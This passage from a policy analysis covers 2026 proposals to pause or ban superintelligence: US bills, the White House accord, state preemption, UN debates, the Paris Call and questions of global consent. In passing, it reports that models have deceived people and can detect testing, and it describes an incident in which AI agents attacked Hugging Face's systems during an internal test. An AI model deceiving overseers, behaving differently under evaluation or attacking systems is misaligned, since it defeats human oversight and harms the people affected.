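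Reason also objected that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk. Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, and they know that earlier models have deceived people. A prosecutor could therefore argue that anyone who started a large training run acted recklessly.

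Casar had said in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That answers the charge that the bill would stop AI altogether, but not the charge that it would criminalise the leading models. The sponsors could reply that they intend to cover those models because they consider them dangerous. In that case, they are asking for much more than a ban on a technology that nobody has built yet, and the 68% of likely voters who supported a pause and a ban in the Data for Progress poll may not have understood the proposal that way. If the sponsors do not intend to cover those models, Congress could fix the problem by letting the department license systems with precursor traits.

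### Casar's narrower ban

In November Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. A day earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. In an interview released on November 11, Casar called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement a priority for the new Congress and said he thought it might attract Republicans.

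When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. But Reason noted that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. What the ban covers would depend almost entirely on that definition. If a company's researchers used AI to finish a year-long project in six months, the AI might count as greatly accelerating research, which would make it illegal under the larger bill. Amodei's proposed speed limit would allow the project because people were still running it.

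A narrow ban with the larger bill's wording would therefore apply to current practice at every frontier company, while one with Amodei's wording might change very little. A workable law would probably need a measurable limit, such as Lifland's preferred cap on computing power for AI research.

In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported. Under US law, a declared national emergency gives the president extra powers, but a senator's use of the phrase has no such effect.

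### Other bills in Congress

Sanders had already tried to slow AI in March 2026, when he introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Companies could keep training models in existing data centres, so the bill would limit growth more than it would limit any particular model. It would also give the industry a reason to want a safety law, since only a law could end the moratorium.

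Some Republicans also take superintelligence seriously. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill to create a federal programme for testing advanced AI. If superintelligence seemed likely, officials would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation. They would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment. Hawley's approach postpones the decision until the government has its own evidence. This would help legislators who don't trust the companies' risk reports, but a year is a long time if insiders are right about the pace of AI research.

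The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a milder proposal, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, prepared as a discussion draft in June. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office lists terms that the draft would define in law, including "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization". The definitions also cover acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. Companies now set those levels themselves, so defining them in law would transfer that authority to Congress, even if the law never stopped a training run.

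### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, six days after Sanders and Casar published their bill, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Elon Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among the attendees. Leaders of six companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

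The signatories promised four layers of checks on their frontier models:

1. internal controls
2. internal audits
3. audits by independent outsiders
4. oversight by the company's board

Large American companies already have a similar arrangement for their accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires executives to certify their companies' financial reports and threatens them with prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A separate public body inspects the auditors. The accord has similar layers but no penalties or inspectors, so an alarming audit might reach only the board.

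*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) confirmed that the accord creates no legally binding rules. A signatory that ignored it might still face action from the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving consumers, or lawsuits from investors it misled. But a promise to have "controls" is vague enough that a company could keep it with very weak ones. None of the reported commitments would limit how capable a model could become.

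The accord could become legally binding. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that it leaves open the possibility of later legislation, and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. An earlier example gives little reason to expect this. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised President Biden that they would have outsiders test their models before release, but Congress never made that promise law.

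Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

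Trump also signed an executive order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He had complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The change would not affect the Sanders and Casar bill, which has its own definition. It could confuse the public debate, though, because the government's term now covers even spam filters, while campaigners use it for the technology they want to ban. Pollsters who ask about "superintelligence" may have to define the term more carefully.

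The public knows less about how the government itself examines new models. Trump's order of June 2 invited companies to share models before release, but the White House kept the framework for reviewing them confidential. On September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and others sent Trump a letter asking him to publish it. Voters can't judge whether officials are careful enough if they don't know what officials check. Some details of the tests may need to stay secret, because a company that knew them could prepare its model to pass, but the procedure and the standard for approval could be public.

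### The United Nations and the hotline with China

Trump rejects international control of AI more firmly than he rejects regulation at home. At the UN General Assembly on September 22, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" it. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February, presenting this as a way for each country to keep control of its own AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

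China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington the same week. Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits on AI with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". The two governments reportedly agreed to a hotline for AI incidents, a much smaller step, though its terms are unconfirmed. Within days Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

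Opposing a global regulator while setting up a hotline is consistent, because a hotline leaves each government free to do as it likes. It could still prevent a disaster. If a swarm of AI agents from an American company broke into Chinese hospitals during a test, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US military. With a hotline, US officials could quickly explain what had happened, and both sides could work to shut the agents down. Scher and colleagues list hotlines among the first steps towards the much stricter agreement they propose.

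A hotline works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The caller also needs to know what has happened. The White House relies on AI companies to report accidents voluntarily, so if a company were slow to do so, the president could have no information to give Xi.

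### State laws and the voters behind them

A few states have gone further than Congress. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York then adopted Alex Bores's bill. Both states have made some of the companies' promises enforceable, but neither forbids companies to build more capable models.

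Republican leaders in Congress tried to block state AI laws in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort to remove it after briefly supporting, then rejecting, a five-year compromise. That September a House member proposed a temporary moratorium on certain state AI laws in a separate bill. The last action on that bill was its referral to a dozen House committees in December 2025, according to Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025).

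Trump then tried to bypass Congress by ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so a lasting solution still requires legislation. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes the White House's proposed framework, which would override state AI laws and create no new regulator.

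Blackburn now has her own bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* act. Its full title refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", and the initials spell TRUMP AMERICA AI. The bill is also intended to protect children and creators, whom state laws were already meant to protect when she opposed the moratorium in 2025.

Supporters of a single national rule have a democratic argument as well as a commercial one. About one in nine Americans live in California, but its rules for OpenAI or Anthropic affect the models that everyone else uses. People in Ohio can't vote for California's legislature. If everyone affected should have a say, Congress is a better place to decide about AGI than the California legislature.

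This argument works only if Congress sets rules of its own. If a federal law set a national safety standard and overrode weaker state ones, Ohioans would gain influence and Californians would give some up. If it overrode state rules without replacing them, the companies would decide, so Californians would lose their say and Ohioans would gain none. The 2025 moratorium was mostly of the second kind, so even someone who thinks AI is a national question has good reason to oppose it.

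Congress could also set a minimum standard and let states go further, as Amodei would in most areas. That gives California more power than its size justifies, since companies might follow its rules everywhere instead of training a separate model for each state. Someone who expects catastrophe should still prefer a minimum, because a state that is too strict mainly slows companies down, whereas a federal standard that is too weak leaves people in every state exposed. Someone who mainly fears falling behind China should prefer one national limit.

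Even a federal law that stopped states from regulating AI models might leave them some power over AI development. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power stations until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste. A power company sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium. The federal government had exclusive authority over nuclear safety, but California had justified the moratorium on economic grounds. States might similarly be able to refuse data centres because of electricity prices, unless Congress took that power away too. The data centre moratoriums that governors promised in the 2026 midterms may therefore be harder for federal law to override than the governors realised.

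### The case against a halt

Trump's main argument is that AI is a race with one winner. He told reporters and diplomats at the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". Vance had made the argument more carefully in May 2025, when Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China might keep going and leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

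The two parts of Trump's argument support opposite conclusions. If the winner takes everything, slowing down alone is very dangerous, but a country that is far ahead has room to slow down, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. Trump has declined to ask China for a verified pause, and Vance's worry doesn't justify that refusal, because it is about a pause that China doesn't match.

Casar has heard a similar objection from people in the tech industry, who don't want a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. His bill would start the American pause immediately and have the new department work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence elsewhere. If those talks failed, the ban would still bind American companies. The sponsors would have to argue that superintelligence is too dangerous for the United States to build even if China might, which is harder than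 arguing for a treaty.

The objection to global governance is partly about accountability, since Americans can vote out a president but not the officials of an international agency. That is a fair concern about an agency with wide discretion, but it applies less to a treaty with fixed limits, because two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it and a later president could withdraw. Kratsios's appeal to sovereignty also looks less persuasive from the perspective of a small country, whose government can control its own AI but can't stop an American company from building something that endangers its people.

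Others in Washington object more to regulation than to a treaty. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in 2025 that the United States had won the internet economy with light rules in the 1990s while Europe held itself back with heavy ones. On this view, early regulation prevents some products and companies from ever being created, so nobody can count the loss. This is a strong argument against detailed rules for ordinary uses of AI. It applies to superintelligence only if mistakes can be corrected later, as they mostly could with the internet, and the bill's supporters deny that they can.

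Reason's criticism is narrower and therefore harder to dismiss. Someone who accepts every warning about superintelligence can still think that a law carrying prison sentences should clearly define what is illegal.

### Where the measures stood in early December 2026

| Measure | Who would decide about frontier AI | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress for superintelligence, a new department for other advanced AI | Introduced in September; not law |
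| Casar's ban on recursive self-improvement | Depends on the text | A stated priority for the next Congress |
| Sanders's data centre moratorium | Congress | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in March |
| Hawley's testing programme | Congress, after advice from federal officials | Introduced in 2025; not law |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Depends on the final text | Discussion draft from June |
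| White House framework on state laws | Congress, with no new regulator | A proposal to Congress |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The companies and their boards | Signed on September 29; voluntary |
| Hotline with China | Neither government gains power over the other's AI | Reportedly agreed; terms unconfirmed |

Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new one meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Cappelletti thought the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass under the Republicans, but the new Congress will be more receptive because Democrats won control in November. Trump can still veto any bill it passes, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats would need many Republican votes to do that, so Casar's hope of Republican support for a narrower bill matters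 more than the size of the Democratic victory.

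## How the United Nations and other governments have answered

An act of Congress could stop most of the leading AI companies, but not the Chinese ones. Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China, and many of their governments spoke about AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. They asked for tests, common standards and perhaps a new international institution, but not for anyone to stop training more capable models.

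### The scientific panel and the secretary-general

On September 21, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack, Aguirre reported. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025. According to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, by the UN's information centre for western Europe (UNRIC), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio had already said that he saw no sign of AI development slowing and that frontier models could detect when someone was testing them.

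The panel cannot call for a halt because its mandate is to assess evidence without prescribing policy, but it might still be useful to people who want one. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence made "broad scientific consensus" a condition for lifting the ban it proposed but did not say who would certify that consensus. A panel with members from every region would be a more credible judge than experts chosen by the companies. However, it could only describe what scientists believe about the risk, and somebody else would have to decide whether that risk was acceptable.

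The next day António Guterres, in his farewell address to world leaders as secretary-general, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Amodei had used "pacing" that month to mean taking more time on safety without halting training. Guterres also proposed an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A secretary-general can persuade governments but has no power to give them orders, and the phrase "responsible pacing" doesn't define when a company should stop.

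### The Finnish and Norwegian declaration

On September 21, the President of the Republic of Finland published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The 22 leaders who signed it came from 20 countries, according to a Finnish press release from the president's office, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included Finland's president and prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Aguirre described the statement as a declaration that AI must stay under human control, but wrote that 22 countries, rather than 22 leaders, had adopted it.

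The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to scientific expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

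Testing before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test. The proposed institution comes closest to a way of halting AI, because the states it brought together could agree to stop. But the signatories asked countries only to "explore" the idea and did not say what the thresholds should be.

A few days earlier, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had given a stronger reason for action, arguing that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). By that comparison the declaration is mild, since Norway requires a licence to export weapons.

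By September 25, leaders from 26 countries supported the call for global oversight of AI, including France, which joined on September 23. The United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland did not, and the text is not binding, according to the Turkish-language article *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026). The 20 countries that signed at the launch have about half a billion people, or 6% of the world's population. India, which did not sign at the launch, has nearly three times as many people.

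### The Security Council briefing

On September 23, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Speakers included Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents during the five-day attack on its systems.

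Altman said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Taken strictly, this is a conditional halt, because a company without that evidence would have to stop. But his company judges its own evidence, and it released new frontier models two months later.

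He also told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that democratic processes must shape them, Reuters reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Most executives have not gone this far in public. But a company could let voters shape a decision and still make the decision itself, which Lazar and Pascal would call democratic input rather than democratic control.

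Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing them (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Most governments would give up little by accepting a ban on AI-designed biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits the weapons themselves. Verification would matter more, since a later agreement to halt would depend on it. Delangue joined the other two executives in calling for international cooperation and fuller disclosure of incidents.

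Bengio criticized the companies most strongly. He called for governments to license frontier AI and rejected the claim that competition leaves developers no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. He is right that each company could slow down alone, but competition law hinders a joint slowdown. His argument is therefore stronger as a case for government action than as a prediction that the companies will slow down.

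France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. The Russian delegate wanted each country to decide on its own controls and any international talks to be based on consensus, which would let a single government block an agreement. The American delegate, Kratsios, said worries about control were no reason to pause, although neither Altman nor Amodei had asked for a pause.

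The UN Security Council has the power to impose legal obligations on every UN member. In 2004 it required them all to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could in principle require every state to limit AI training too, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a resolution.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies again on November 9 and published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The full text, available on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), refers to the September declaration and goes further in some respects. The companies that signed promised to put in place ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. This promise would have covered the test that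 led to the Hugging Face attack.

The companies promised to have an off switch but did not say when they would use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks effective enforcement, and noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. That promise could become a serious obligation in a country with strict standards, but it requires little where the government has set none.

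Governments promised whistleblowers, including company employees, secure channels for reporting systemic risks without retaliation. These channels could make embedded evaluators more useful by protecting the people they need to talk to. OpenAI signed the text a month after dismissing its three safety researchers.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc's article leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

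Neither the September declaration nor the Paris Call contains any of the international red lines that campaigners had wanted by the end of 2026.

### China, the European Union and Britain

China has not given a clear answer on a halt. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Shang and Tan (2026) write that China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should work together and give equal weight to development and safety. They report nothing from him for or against a halt. Because the United States has already rejected a pause, China can call for cooperation without having to say whether it would accept one.

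The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, but it has not proposed a halt. Perspektif pointed out that von der Leyen's signature on the September declaration did not commit individual EU countries to it. The EU's AI Act imposes extra safety duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold at which the Sanders bill's pause would begin. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw such a model in Europe. But the Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has little power to stop a dangerous training run in California.

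Britain wants binding standards without a ban. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that AI companies themselves were saying governments could not rely on them to prevent disaster, and he agreed with them. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and to seek a single set of global safety standards. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a more promising place to negotiate than a meeting neither would join. That same month, the government refused to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence.

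Sobel's bill is the clearest attempt to legislate a ban outside the United States, but bills without government backing rarely get enough time in the House of Commons to become law. It is unclear whether any other parliament has debated a ban.

| Government | September declaration | Paris Call | Position on a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Did not sign | Did not sign | Rejects a pause |
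| China | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not stated at the Security Council |
| Britain | Not a supporter by September 25 | Signed, according to the Dutch list | Will not back a ban; wants global standards |
| European Union | Commission president signed | Not listed | Regulates models on the European market; has not proposed a halt |
| France | Joined on September 23 | Host and signatory | Wants AI to advance no faster than people can control it |

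Macron's goals for AI make France's position harder to apply. The day before Barrot's speech, he told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that France intended to take part in the frontier AI race. He wanted countries to be able to audit AI without relying on a few private companies. That aim is sensible, but if every region trained frontier models, many more governments would have to agree to a halt.

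### Can governments consent for humanity?

If every government signed a treaty letting companies build superintelligence under international supervision, supporters could reasonably call it the closest the world can get to public consent. Governments can speak for their populations and make companies obey. In most democracies, a major treaty needs parliament's approval, so elected representatives would have to defend their votes. A Kenyan now has no say over a training run in California, but Kenya's government could help negotiate a treaty and refuse to sign a bad one.

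The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is also a precedent for governments protecting everyone through a treaty. Every UN member has ratified it. Some of those governments were dictatorships, but few people think that makes the protocol illegitimate.

Unlike the ozone treaty, which removed a danger, a treaty permitting superintelligence would accept one on everyone's behalf. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates both signed the September declaration, but hereditary rulers govern both countries, so the signatures are weak evidence of what Bahrainis or Emiratis want. Leaving out every unelected government would be worse in some ways, because it would exclude China and its 1.4 billion people. Admitting only full democracies would exclude most of humanity. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, classified countries with about 72% of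 the world's people as autocracies in 2024, but that figure includes India and many other countries that elect their governments.

Governments can have the same conflict of interest as executives. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has put money into OpenAI, so the Emirati government may profit if frontier development continues. American officials hope that development will give them power over China. Even an honest elected government usually wins office on issues other than AI, and a leader can endorse a declaration like September's without asking parliament.

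Counting countries equally creates another problem. The less populous half of the UN's 193 members have less than 5% of the world's people, so a majority of states could approve something that most people oppose. EU governments address a similar problem by requiring most of their laws to have the support of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population. The signatories of the September declaration would have met neither test at its launch. If the same rule applied worldwide, China and India together could come close to blocking an agreement, because they have about 35% of the world's people. A population test would therefore give considerable weight to China's government, which its people cannot vote out.

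A government's signature can make an agreement effective without showing that the public supports it. China has to join a halt, whether or not its government represents Chinese people, because it could otherwise keep building AI. The United States signed nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union for the same reason, and those treaties made Soviet citizens safer even though nobody had consulted them.

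Agreeing to a halt may also require less public consent than agreeing to build superintelligence, because the decision is easier to reverse. A later government could usually withdraw from a halt that its people had opposed, but there might be no later government if a superintelligence escaped control. A halt can still do irreversible harm if it delays cures and people die waiting for them. A lower standard of consent is therefore reasonable only if the risk a halt prevents is greater than the harm it causes, which opponents of a halt dispute.

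Parliamentary votes and a global citizens' assembly could add some of the consent that signatures lack. Neither would fully solve this in autocracies, where parliaments may follow orders and people may be afraid to speak freely.

Countries without frontier companies have another reason to be wary of an agreement between powerful countries. Under a ban on training more capable models, American and Chinese companies could keep their best existing models, while everyone else would lose the chance to catch up. India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason, because the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred all others from having them. The leaders who signed the September declaration insisted that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. South Africa or Kenya could therefore demand guaranteed access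 to existing models and a share in running the inspections before agreeing to a halt.
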